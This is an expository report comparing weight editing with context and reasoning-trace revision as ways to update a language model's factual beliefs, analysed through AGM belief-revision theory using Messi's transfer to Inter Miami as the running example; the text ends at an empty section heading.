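# Coherent belief updates in language models: revising reasoning traces compared with editing weights

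## Where a language model's belief can be changed

Updating a belief in a language model means changing one claim that the model affirms about the world, so that its other answers change where they should and otherwise stay the same. A model learns most of its facts from text written before a cut-off date, and some of those facts are wrong from the start or later go out of date. Retraining the whole model for each correction would cost far too much, so researchers have developed smaller interventions. Some change the model's weights. Others leave the weights alone and change the text that the model works from, which may include reasoning it wrote on its way to an answer.

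*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) treats model editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. The paper also lists reasons to doubt that language models have editable beliefs at all.

### Weights, context and reasoning trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context.

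Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while people use the model. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes how weights work in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A list of numbers representing the text so far passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the list by adding values computed from it, and a final set of weights converts the result into a score for each possible next token. Given the words "Elon Musk was born in", the small 2019 model GPT2-XL continues with "South Africa". The prompt doesn't mention South Africa, so the fact must come from the weights, which make this continuation likely but don't store it as a sentence that someone could look up and rewrite.

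The context is all the text the model can refer to while it generates, including its own output. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training. A sentence in the context can also raise or lower the score of the next token, but only while it stays there.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer. It becomes part of the context as the model writes it. Models that routinely write traces have had extra training in which they produce intermediate tokens and then a separately marked answer. *Position* (2025) warns against treating those tokens as a record of thinking. This section relies only on the fact that later tokens depend on earlier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) demonstrates this dependence with multiplication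 problems. When the experimenters changed an intermediate result in the trace, for instance from a carry of 2 to a carry of 4, the later steps and the final result often changed to match.

A little notation makes the dependence explicit. Write θ for the weights, c for the context (including the question), r for a reasoning trace and a for an answer. Without a trace, the probability of the answer is P(a | c, θ). With one, it is an average over all the traces the model might write:

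P(a) = Σᵣ P(r | c, θ) × P(a | c, r, θ)

The weights and the context enter twice, once in deciding which trace the model writes and again in deciding what answer follows from it.

### Facts as triples

Research on editing usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit keeps the subject and the relation and changes the object: (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use an example that will serve throughout:

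(Lionel Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain) → (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami)

The footballer joined Inter Miami in the summer of 2023 and was still there at the end of November 2026, according to 442's *2026* (2026), an Argentine sports site's review of his year. Recent models were trained on text that includes this fact. The example concerns a model whose training text ends before the move, and it represents any fact that changed after a model's cut-off.

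When a model is updated with the fact that Messi has moved to Inter Miami, its beliefs about three related facts should change to different degrees. His league must change from France's Ligue 1 to Major League Soccer in North America, because a player plays in his club's league. To get this right, the model must already hold the fact that Inter Miami belongs to Major League Soccer and combine it with the new one. His country of residence probably changes from France to the United States. Footballers tend to live near their clubs but don't have to, so the model should shift its probabilities, though it is hard to say exactly how far. Its belief about who his mother is should not change.

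Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the further facts that a model must add, alter or delete after an edit, and "severity" for the number of those facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be a severe edit, since the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city would also have to change. Giving the musician Prince one more sibling would affect fewer facts, and the new sibling would simply be added to the list, since a person can have several. Messi's transfer requires a replacement because he plays for one club at a time, so a model that learned "Inter Miami" but still affirmed "Paris Saint-Germain" would contradict itself.

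### What counts as a model belief

In this report, a language model believes a statement if it affirms the statement with a probability above some threshold, given particular weights, a particular context and a particular mode. The mode is either answering directly or answering after a written reasoning trace. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a model is asked a hundred times, in one mode, which team Messi plays for. If it names Inter Miami 95 times, then under those conditions it counts as believing that he plays there. This definition is enough to compare editing methods without settling the disputed question of whether language models believe things the way people do.

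The threshold comes from the Lockean thesis in the theory of knowledge, which holds that to believe something is to find it sufficiently probable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply it to 12 models, though they estimate the probabilities from the models' internal states and not from their answers. Their results also show that the definition has to mention the context, because a model that believes a statement in isolation may not believe it alongside another. They measured how often each statement a model believed stayed above the threshold when conditioned on other statements that the model did not reject. On average, the typical model's beliefs about the locations of cities stayed above it in 88% of these pairings, compared with 71% for beliefs about which drugs treat which conditions.

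There is some evidence that attributing beliefs to language models is useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether an observer can predict a model's responses to new prompts from a single hidden quantity, inferred from the model's outputs and interpreted as a degree of belief. For highly capable models, the observer can. Hase and colleagues raise two doubts that still matter. A model trained on the writing of many people may imitate different speakers in different contexts, in which case there is no single set of beliefs to edit. A model may also give an answer a probability of 80%, or be certain to produce the words "I am 80% sure", and these two kinds of confidence can disagree. Tying each belief to a stated context largely addresses the first doubt, but the second remains, so anyone who reports a model's belief has to say which kind of confidence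 they measured.

The definition should include the mode, meaning whether reasoning is on or off, because the same weights can give different answers with and without a trace. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used models that can run in either mode. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrongly named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. If those answers are typical of what the model gives when asked repeatedly, its belief differs between the two modes.

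The effect also appears in ordinary cases. On a set of 1,000 factual questions, about 90% of which need no chaining of facts, the model's direct answers were right 20.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced its trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of what the trace says. The Nepal case shows that content matters too. The researchers extracted the facts from the trace, removed the one that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The model then got the king right, while meaningless filler of similar length did not help. A compatible explanation from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) is that the weights hold the fact, but the model does not recall it from the question alone.

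With edited facts, a model can instead do worse when it reasons than in direct mode. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) found that, after several kinds of weight edit, models often gave the new answer to the original question but struggled to use it in questions that required reasoning, especially when told to reason step by step. *CRANE* (2026) reports a starker failure in models that take images as well as text. The edit had been made correctly and would have passed a test in direct mode alone, but the reasoning trace cited what the picture showed and rejected the new fact.

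Users do not always control whether a model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to its current models, developers can switch reasoning off at most settings in Claude Haiku 5.5, but not in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. These models may still skip the reasoning trace when a request is simple. In the same conversation, a model could then answer a question about Messi's team directly but reason before answering a harder one about his league.

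### Four ways to intervene

Someone who wants the model to answer "Inter Miami" can change its weights, its context or its reasoning trace. Either an outside party or the model itself can revise the trace.

| Intervention | What changes | Which queries it can affect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Some of the model's weights | Every query to that copy of the model, in both modes | Until someone changes or replaces the weights again |
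| Context edit | The input text | Queries whose context includes the new fact | As long as the text stays in the context |
| Trace revision by an outside party | The reasoning text, which someone else rewrites or adds to | The answer that follows, and later ones if the trace stays in the context | One response, or as long as the trace stays |
| Trace revision by the model | The reasoning text, which the model corrects as it writes | The answer that follows, and later ones if the trace stays in the context | One response, or as long as the trace stays |

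A weight edit replaces θ with new weights θ′, using algorithms designed to encode one triple and change nothing else. This is attractive because every later user gets the edited model without having to supply anything, but it calls for care because they also get any side effects. A changed answer also does not show that the model represents the new fact the way it represented the old one. Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to output that Elon Musk was born in Germany. In the original model, the first sign of South Africa appeared among the ten highest-scoring tokens at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24, so the model apparently computed the new answer differently.

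In a context edit, someone writes the new fact into the input. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that", because many of their test edits were false and contradicted what the model had learned. For a true update, such as Messi leaving Paris Saint-Germain, a plain statement would do. The weights don't change, so if another user asks the same question without the added sentence, the model still answers Paris Saint-Germain. To correct the answer for every user, an operator can add the new fact to every conversation or keep an edit store, an external list of corrected facts that the model can look up as it reasons.

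An outside party can revise the trace without changing the model's weights or the user's question. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced EditCoT, in which the model first writes a trace, a separately trained editor rewrites it to reflect new facts, over several rounds if necessary, and the model answers from the result. Suppose the question is which league Messi plays in, and the trace reads "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. Paris Saint-Germain plays in Ligue 1. So the answer is Ligue 1." The editor can't just change the club in the first step, because the remaining steps would still give Ligue 1. It has to rewrite those steps too, or delete them and let the model continue from the corrected step. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) takes the second approach, inserting or revising tokens while the model is still writing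 the trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) placed a hint at the start of the trace. The model continued as though it had written the hint itself, and the researchers then checked whether the answer left out something it normally included.

All of this requires access to the trace, which customers of the large AI companies often lack. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, along with an encrypted copy of the full text that developers must send back unaltered. Only the company could carry out the third intervention on such models, though anyone can do it on a model whose weights are free to download.

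The model can also revise its own trace by noticing a problem in a step and writing a different one. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from models trained to reason at length, against 3–15% for comparison models. Those figures count how often self-correction occurs, and a correction can be wrong. A model can correct itself only with information from its weights or context. In the case of the tenth king of Nepal, the weights held the right answer. But a model whose training stopped before Messi's transfer will not arrive at Inter Miami, however carefully it checks its reasoning, unless a user, a document or a search tool provides the news. For new facts, then, self-revision works together with a context edit. The added text supplies the fact, and the model may or may not work out what follows from it in the trace.

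How long a revised trace affects the model depends on whether it stays in the context after the answer. Anthropic's recent models keep the traces of earlier turns by default, while its older ones drop them when the user sends a new message. If a trace concluded that Messi plays in Major League Soccer and the user then asks where he lives, a recent model still has that trace in its context, while an older one has only the visible conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newest models each trace is valid only with the exact conversation that came before it. If a developer corrects an earlier message, the later traces fail a check, and the system either rejects the request or discards the traces. Adding the correction as a new message avoids this, but leaves the old statement in the context.

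Any of the four interventions might get the model to name Inter Miami when someone asks for Messi's team. The transfer also affects many other answers, such as his league, his teammates, the city where he plays home matches, and perhaps where he lives. Philosophers and logicians have proposed postulates for how a rational agent should change its beliefs in such a case, and experimenters have written thousands of test questions. Both concern whether the model's answers to all the related questions are consistent with one another after each intervention.

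## What the theory of belief revision requires

An agent who learns that Messi has transferred to Inter Miami has to stop believing that he plays for Paris Saint-Germain, but logic alone doesn't determine which other beliefs to give up. The agent could give up the belief that he plays in France's Ligue 1, or keep it and conclude that Inter Miami has joined that league, which is absurd but consistent. The theory of belief revision is an attempt to specify which of these changes a rational agent may make.

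The standard account of belief revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had studied conditional sentences. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls AGM the "gold standard" of the field.

AGM represents an agent by a belief set K, which contains every statement the agent is committed to. K equals Cn(K), the set of all its logical consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three operations on such a set. Expansion, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), adds a statement p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other statements that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes any statements that must be removed to keep the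 set consistent. Consistency matters because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so an agent with one contradiction in its belief set is committed to every statement in the language.

### The eight postulates

AGM doesn't prescribe a single correct way to revise. It gives conditions that any rational method should meet:

| Postulate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains everything that follows from it |
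| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent believes the new statement |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and p together |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p doesn't contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all |
| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | Only a self-contradictory input can make the agent inconsistent |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the input makes no difference |
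| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q fits with what the agent believes after learning p, learning both together loses nothing either |

The last two postulates concern conjunctions. Suppose an agent learns that Messi plays for Inter Miami, and its resulting beliefs leave open whether he lives in Florida. Learning both facts at once should then have the same effect as learning about the club first and then adding that he lives in Florida. Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that these postulates generalise inclusion and vacuity, which are the special case where the first fact learned is a logical truth and so tells the agent nothing.

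Camargo also stresses that the postulates describe rational revision. On this view, people who break them, as they often do, are revising irrationally. The postulates have critics even as ideals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes success as the most controversial of the basic six. An agent might reasonably find a statement so implausible that nothing could persuade it. In a variant called credibility-limited revision, the agent revises only by statements it considers credible. Something like this would suit a chatbot whose users sometimes tell it false things.

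Revision can also be built out of the other two operations. The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, is:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent gives up its belief that Messi does not play for Inter Miami, and then adds the belief that he does. After the first step it has no view on whether he plays there, so the second step can't produce a contradiction.

The most disputed postulate for contraction is recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost in the removal. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A woman reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, though her only evidence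 for this was the novel.

### Messi's transfer as a choice between worlds

The postulates are easier to picture with possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The agent ranks worlds by plausibility, with 0 for the most plausible, and believes whatever is true in all the rank-0 worlds. Here are five worlds for an agent that hasn't heard about the transfer. The ranks are made up, and a full ranking would cover every other combination.

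| World | Team | League | Lives in | Mother | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris Saint-Germain | Ligue 1 | France | As believed now | 0 |
| B | Inter Miami | Major League Soccer | United States | As believed now | 1 |
| C | Inter Miami | Major League Soccer | France | As believed now | 2 |
| D | Inter Miami | Ligue 1 | France | As believed now | 3 |
| E | Inter Miami | Major League Soccer | United States | Someone else | 4 |

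The agent learns that Messi plays for Inter Miami. That rules out world A, and the most plausible world left is B. The agent therefore now believes that he plays in Major League Soccer and lives in the United States, and its belief about his mother stays the same. World D, where Inter Miami has joined the French league, is consistent with the news but less plausible than B, so the agent disregards it.

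If B and C both had rank 1, both would survive. The agent would still change its mind about the league, because it is the same in both worlds, but it would have no belief about where Messi lives.

The Levi identity reaches the same result in two steps. Contraction adds the most plausible Inter Miami world to the worlds the agent considers possible, which gives A and B. The agent then believes only what is true in both, including who Messi's mother is. Adding the new fact removes A and leaves B.

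Adam Grove proved in 1988 that this procedure satisfies all eight AGM postulates whichever ranking is used, and that every revision method that satisfies them corresponds to some ranking.

### Why unrelated beliefs need their own postulate

Awkwardly, Grove's result covers foolish rankings as well as sensible ones. If world E had rank 1 and B had rank 4, the agent would hear about the transfer and conclude that Messi has a different mother, and its revision would still satisfy all eight postulates.

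The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a more drastic case. Consider an agent that adds new statements normally when they fit its beliefs, but when a statement p contradicts them, throws out everything and keeps only p and its logical consequences:

K ∗ p = Cn({p}) whenever ¬p ∈ K

This also satisfies AGM. Vacuity doesn't prevent it, because vacuity covers only statements that don't contradict the old beliefs. Inclusion doesn't prevent it either, because it only requires the new beliefs to lie within K + p, which contains every statement when p contradicts K. In the table of worlds, this agent gives rank 1 to every world except A. After the news, B, C, D and E are all equally plausible, and the agent knows Messi's team but nothing about his league, his home or his mother.

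Closure applies only to the beliefs that remain, so this agent does not conclude that Messi plays in Major League Soccer. That conclusion follows from the transfer together with the belief that Inter Miami plays in that league, which the agent has discarded. Getting ripple effects right therefore depends as much on keeping the right old beliefs as on drawing the right conclusions.

In *Belief revision and rational inference*, Freund and Lehmann (1994) call a revision "severe" when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs and "mild" when it doesn't. They observe that AGM doesn't seem to enforce keeping as many old beliefs as possible in the severe case. Almost every edit to a language model is severe, because edits are usually meant to replace an answer the model already gives. Oddly, Freund and Lehmann recommend a ninth postulate under which the outcome of a severe revision depends only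 on the new statement. Two agents who disagreed about Messi's mother but both placed him in Paris would then have to agree about his mother after learning of his transfer. Freund and Lehmann defend the postulate as the right addition within AGM's framework, but concede that many readers will dislike it at first.

Parikh, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, took the opposite course and added a condition that protects irrelevant beliefs. Suppose the agent's beliefs divide into two groups, A and B, that share no elementary statements, so that K = Cn(A ∪ B). If the new statement p uses only the vocabulary of A, the revision should change only the A part, and in particular:

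B ⊆ K ∗ p

If Messi's team and league belong to A and his mother belongs to B, the agent must keep its belief about his mother. In *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, Kourousias and Makinson show how to modify AGM's operations so that they always satisfy this condition.

The relevance condition protects fewer beliefs when more of them are connected. An agent who believes that Messi always lives near his mother has connected her address to his club, so the condition no longer protects the agent's belief about her address from revision when the agent learns of his transfer. In a large body of general knowledge, chains of such connections may join most topics. The condition is then only a minimum requirement, and people who write tests for language models still have to judge which facts an edit should leave alone.

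### Repeated revision and retraction

AGM's postulates deal with a single revision of one belief set. They say little about what should happen when more news arrives, including news that the first report was wrong. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that AGM is too weak to preserve conditional beliefs, such as "if Messi has left Paris, he has gone to Miami", over a series of observations. They add four postulates:

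- DP1: if q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Learning that Messi plays for an American club and then that he plays for Inter Miami has the same result as learning only the second.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. A later report that contradicts an earlier one cancels its effect.
- DP3: if p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q. If learning q would have led the agent to believe p anyway, learning p beforehand doesn't prevent this.
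- DP4: if ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (K ∗ p) ∗ q. If learning q would not have led the agent to reject p, learning p beforehand doesn't make it do so.

DP2 gives a standard for retraction. Suppose the agent hears that Messi has joined Inter Miami, adjusts its beliefs, and then hears that he hasn't. DP2 requires it to end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the denial. Since the agent originally believed he hadn't joined, the denial alone would have changed nothing, by vacuity. It must therefore return to its original beliefs that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, in Ligue 1, in France. An agent that went back to naming the old club but still placed Messi in the United States would violate DP2.

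The agent keeps the order of worlds within the Inter Miami group and within the other group, but shifts one group relative to the other. World B moves to rank 0 and world A moves up to, say, rank 1, so the agent can return to it if the report turns out to be false. The agent therefore has to remember a ranking as well as a list of beliefs.

Two agents can have the same beliefs and respond differently to the same news. For example, one agent might hold two separate beliefs, that Messi plays in Paris and that he lives in France. Another might believe that he plays in Paris, and that he lives in France if and only if he plays in Paris. They give identical answers about where he plays and where he lives. When they learn that he has left Paris, the first still believes he lives in France and the second doesn't. A question-and-answer test before an edit can't tell two such models apart.

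Freund and Lehmann found that the original version of DP2 contradicted AGM because it applied revision to belief sets alone. In their proof, p is a contradiction and q is a logical truth. Revising any belief set by a contradiction gives the same inconsistent set, so DP2 makes K ∗ q the same for every K. But a logical truth adds no information, so K ∗ q should be K for any consistent K. All consistent belief sets would then be identical, which is false. The 1997 version avoids the problem by applying revision to belief states, which include the ranking.

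*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2019) proved that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are inconsistent with Parikh's relevance condition. Both seem reasonable for corrections to a language model, which should leave other topics alone and be reversible. But no method can satisfy both in every case, so an editing method that occasionally violates one isn't necessarily bad.

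### Correcting a mistake or recording a change

Messi's transfer raises a further complication because the agent's old belief, that he played for Paris Saint-Germain, was true until he left. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision, in which an agent learns more about a fixed situation, from update, in which it learns that the situation has changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with an agent who knows there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells her there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells her that a person has just put a book on the table, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may already have been there.

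Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates for update treat the agent's beliefs as one long statement μ and write μ ⋄ p for the result of updating it by p. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, set the eight postulates beside AGM's:

- U1 matches success: the agent believes p after the update.
- U2 is a weaker form of inclusion and vacuity. If the agent already believes p, nothing changes.
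- U3 and U4 correspond, with small differences, to consistency and extensionality.
- U5 corresponds to superexpansion.
- U6: if updating by p would make the agent believe q, and updating by q would make it believe p, then both updates have the same result.
- U7: if μ settles every question, then whatever the agent would believe after updating by p, and also after updating by q, it believes after updating by "p or q".
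- U8: (μ₁ ∨ μ₂) ⋄ p is equivalent to (μ₁ ⋄ p) ∨ (μ₂ ⋄ p). The agent updates each possibility separately and then combines the results.

U8 explains the example of the book and the magazine. If the table held only the book, it still does, and if it held only the magazine, it now holds both. When the agent combines the two cases, she is sure that the book is on the table but unsure whether the magazine is. Under revision, she would have ruled out the case where the table held only the magazine.

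Friedman and Halpern argue that what matters is whether statements have dates, and that the usual contrast between a fixed and a changing world is somewhat misleading. A later transfer can make "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" false, but not "Messi played for Paris Saint-Germain in May 2023". If every statement has a date, update is very close to AGM revision, and the main remaining difference is that some pairs of worlds may not be ranked relative to each other.

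Editing requests rarely include dates. The standard triple for Messi gives an old object and a new one, without indicating whether the old one was ever right. His transfer is clearly an update, so an edited model should still believe that he played in Paris in May 2023. Correcting a fact that the model learned wrongly is a revision, so the model should also stop believing that the old fact was true in the past. Most tests instead replace a true answer with a false one, such as "The Space Needle is in London". Since these requests mention no event that moved the tower from Seattle, revision is the more natural reading. But an update is also possible, and the two readings give different answers about where visitors to the 1962 World's Fair saw the Space Needle.

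### Degrees of belief

AGM handles only full belief, so a statement is either in the belief set or not. Hase and colleagues use Bayesian epistemology as their gold standard instead, since it also covers how strongly an agent believes something. A Bayesian agent gives each statement a credence between 0 and 1. Its credences have to obey the laws of probability, so that, for example, its credences in a statement and in its negation add up to 1. When it learns some evidence e, its new credence in a hypothesis h is its old credence in h given e:

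P_new(h) = P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

This better answers the question of where Messi lives. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that he lives in the United States if he plays for Inter Miami, and 2% if he plays for Paris Saint-Germain. If the news makes the agent 95% sure that he has moved to Inter Miami, its credence that he lives in the United States should be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 86%. Hase and colleagues use sums of this kind to score edits in their own experiment.

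To apply this standard, someone has to get credences out of a language model, which directly supplies only probabilities of tokens. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of answers that assent, as(p), with that of answers that dissent, ds(p):

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

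If a model gives "yes" and its equivalents a probability of 0.6, "no" and its equivalents 0.2, and evasive answers the rest, its credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The definition doesn't require cr(p) and cr(¬p) to add up to 1, so an experimenter can check whether they do. The method can't detect a model that lies about what it believes.

The case for obeying the laws of probability is based on accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between an agent's credences and the truth, with 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, so a lower score is better. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.5 in ¬p scores 0.34 if p is true and 0.74 if p is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that does better whatever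 the facts are.

The Bayesian standard sometimes conflicts with closure. Suppose the belief threshold is still 0.8, and a model has a credence of 0.85 that Messi plays for Inter Miami and 0.85 that Inter Miami plays in Major League Soccer. If the two are independent, its credence in their conjunction is about 0.72, so it believes each statement but not the conjunction, even though its credences are coherent. AGM treats this as an error, but a Bayesian expects it because small doubts add up. Even a rational agent is therefore more likely to be unsure about long multi-hop questions.

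### From postulates to tests

Most of the questions researchers ask when testing edited models correspond roughly to parts of the theory. The pairings below are an interpretation, because AGM describes ideal agents with formal languages and the tests only approximate its conditions.

| Test | Example after the Messi edit | Closest condition | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Which team does Messi play for? | Success | A test usually tries only a few prompts |
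| Paraphrase | Which club has Messi under contract? | Extensionality | The test rewords the question, while extensionality concerns rewording the edit |
| Old answer | Does Messi play for Paris Saint-Germain? | Consistency | A model can contradict itself in places nobody asks about |
| Implied facts | Which league does Messi play in? | Closure | The model also has to keep the belief that links the club to its league |
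| Untouched facts | Who is Messi's mother? | Parikh's relevance condition | Someone has to decide which facts are unrelated |
| Withdrawn edit | Which league does he play in, now that the report has proved false? | DP2 | DP2 concerns the whole belief set, and a test samples it |

The paraphrase row is the loosest match. A proper test of extensionality would make the same edit twice, worded once as "Messi plays for Inter Miami" and once as "Inter Miami is Messi's team", and compare all the answers the two edited models give.

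### Whether the norms apply to language models

Hofweber and colleagues would call a toaster arational rather than irrational, because it has no beliefs and so norms of rationality don't apply to it. They ask whether language models are also arational, and their answer depends on how the model was trained.

Hofweber and colleagues hold that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. A model that has only learned to predict text has a different standard, because its internal states need only help it predict the next token, whether or not they are true. The text it learns from also contains many contradictions, so a model that captured this text accurately might give both a statement and its negation a credence above 50%. Requiring that model to be consistent would make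 its predictions worse. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms don't in general apply to a model that has only learned to predict text.

On this account, coherence norms do apply to a model with further training that rewards truthful answers. That training gives the model's internal states a new purpose, which is to represent the truth, and contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Hofweber and colleagues object to their own argument that human raters reward what they think is true, which isn't always what is true. They leave the objection open, but point out that people face a similar problem because their senses show them how things appear, which may not be how things are. The objection doesn't seem to defeat the argument, since a standard can have truth as its goal even when the people applying it make mistakes.

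The two kinds of training make failures hard to interpret. If a model contradicts itself, it may be failing to meet the standard of truth, or it may be reproducing contradictions in its training text. To tell which, an experimenter would have to control how consistent that text was, which isn't possible with the enormous datasets used to train today's models.

Hofweber and colleagues don't think the Bayesian rule for learning applies to language models yet, even those trained to be truthful. The rule tells an agent how to respond to evidence, and they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. A weight edit doesn't look like evidence, because someone changes the model from outside and the model isn't responding to anything. A sentence in the context is a better candidate, since it resembles the testimony that people learn from. Even if a weight edit isn't evidence, the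 norms that govern beliefs at a single time still apply to the edited model. However it came to believe that Messi plays for Inter Miami, it shouldn't also believe that he plays only for Paris Saint-Germain. This is enough to justify most tests of edited models, which examine the beliefs a model ends up with.

An older objection, which applies to people as well as to models, is that any belief set has infinitely many logical consequences and no finite agent can hold them all. Even finite problems can require too much computation. Almeida and Casals (2026) note in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM's operations are co-NP-complete in the worst case, which means that no known method can carry them out efficiently on every large problem. Levi answered the older objection by arguing that a belief set contains what an agent is committed to believing, which is more than it actually believes. Someone who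 accepts the axioms of arithmetic is committed to theorems she has never thought of, and if she denies one of them, a critic can point out that she is contradicting the axioms.

On this reply, closure can still serve as a standard, but it is harder to test. A model that fails to name Messi's league may still have the commitment and only have failed to work out the answer. It is therefore sensible to test consequences that are a step or two away and to record whether the model had a chance to reason first.

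Hase and colleagues accept that belief revision is the right way to think about editing, but they list twelve problems with putting it into practice. Several concern which revision is correct. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and ranking the possible worlds would settle this only if someone could justify the ranking. AGM gives little guidance on how to do so, as Almeida and Casals also observe. Messi's case is easier because everyone knows roughly how footballers' lives work. Developers might also want to check that a model can accept any correction, even that the moon is made of cheese, but nobody can say what else the model should then believe.

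The right response also depends on what the agent believed before. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. Suppose, though, that every raven seen so far was black and only one object in the world remains unobserved. If that object turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain, the apple is almost no evidence. Two rational agents can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Likewise, a model that wrongly believed that Inter Miami plays in the Mexican league would be rational, given that belief, to put Messi in that league, and an evaluator who hadn't checked the belief would blame the edit for the error.

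Edits also come without a source or conversational context. People give more weight to a newspaper than to a stranger, but an editing request doesn't indicate which one it resembles, or whether the model should resist it. It is unclear how much computation a model should use to keep its beliefs consistent. A person who sees something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on, and a model working on a task may have good reason to do the same.

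Three more problems concern the tests. When a model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, the probability it assigns to the animal being venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much, and averaging their opinions can produce a number that none of them holds. Some test questions also have no single answer. One dataset gives Tom Hanks's profession as "actor", while a Google search lists 13 professions. Finally, earlier work found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake, so tests built on false edits may overstate how reliably editing makes the corrections people need.

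The remaining problems concern whether a model has beliefs that anyone can edit. Besides the doubts about imitated speakers and the two kinds of confidence, Hase and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may be more like a database, which its maintainers are responsible for keeping consistent. Training for truthfulness pushes models towards a single, fairly consistent outlook, but nobody knows how far. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model being generally inconsistent, or its imitation of inconsistent text.

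Even a model with one stable set of beliefs might have no way of revising them. Its original training used a fixed body of text and its later training used a fixed set of human judgements, so neither required it to reconcile new facts with its existing beliefs. Hase and colleagues mention some evidence that models learn more from reliable sources during further training, which may be an early form of this ability. But a typical weight edit only adjusts the model until "Inter Miami" becomes the likely answer to one question, and they see no obvious reason for that to change its answer about the league too.

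## How a weight edit works and why its consequences do not follow

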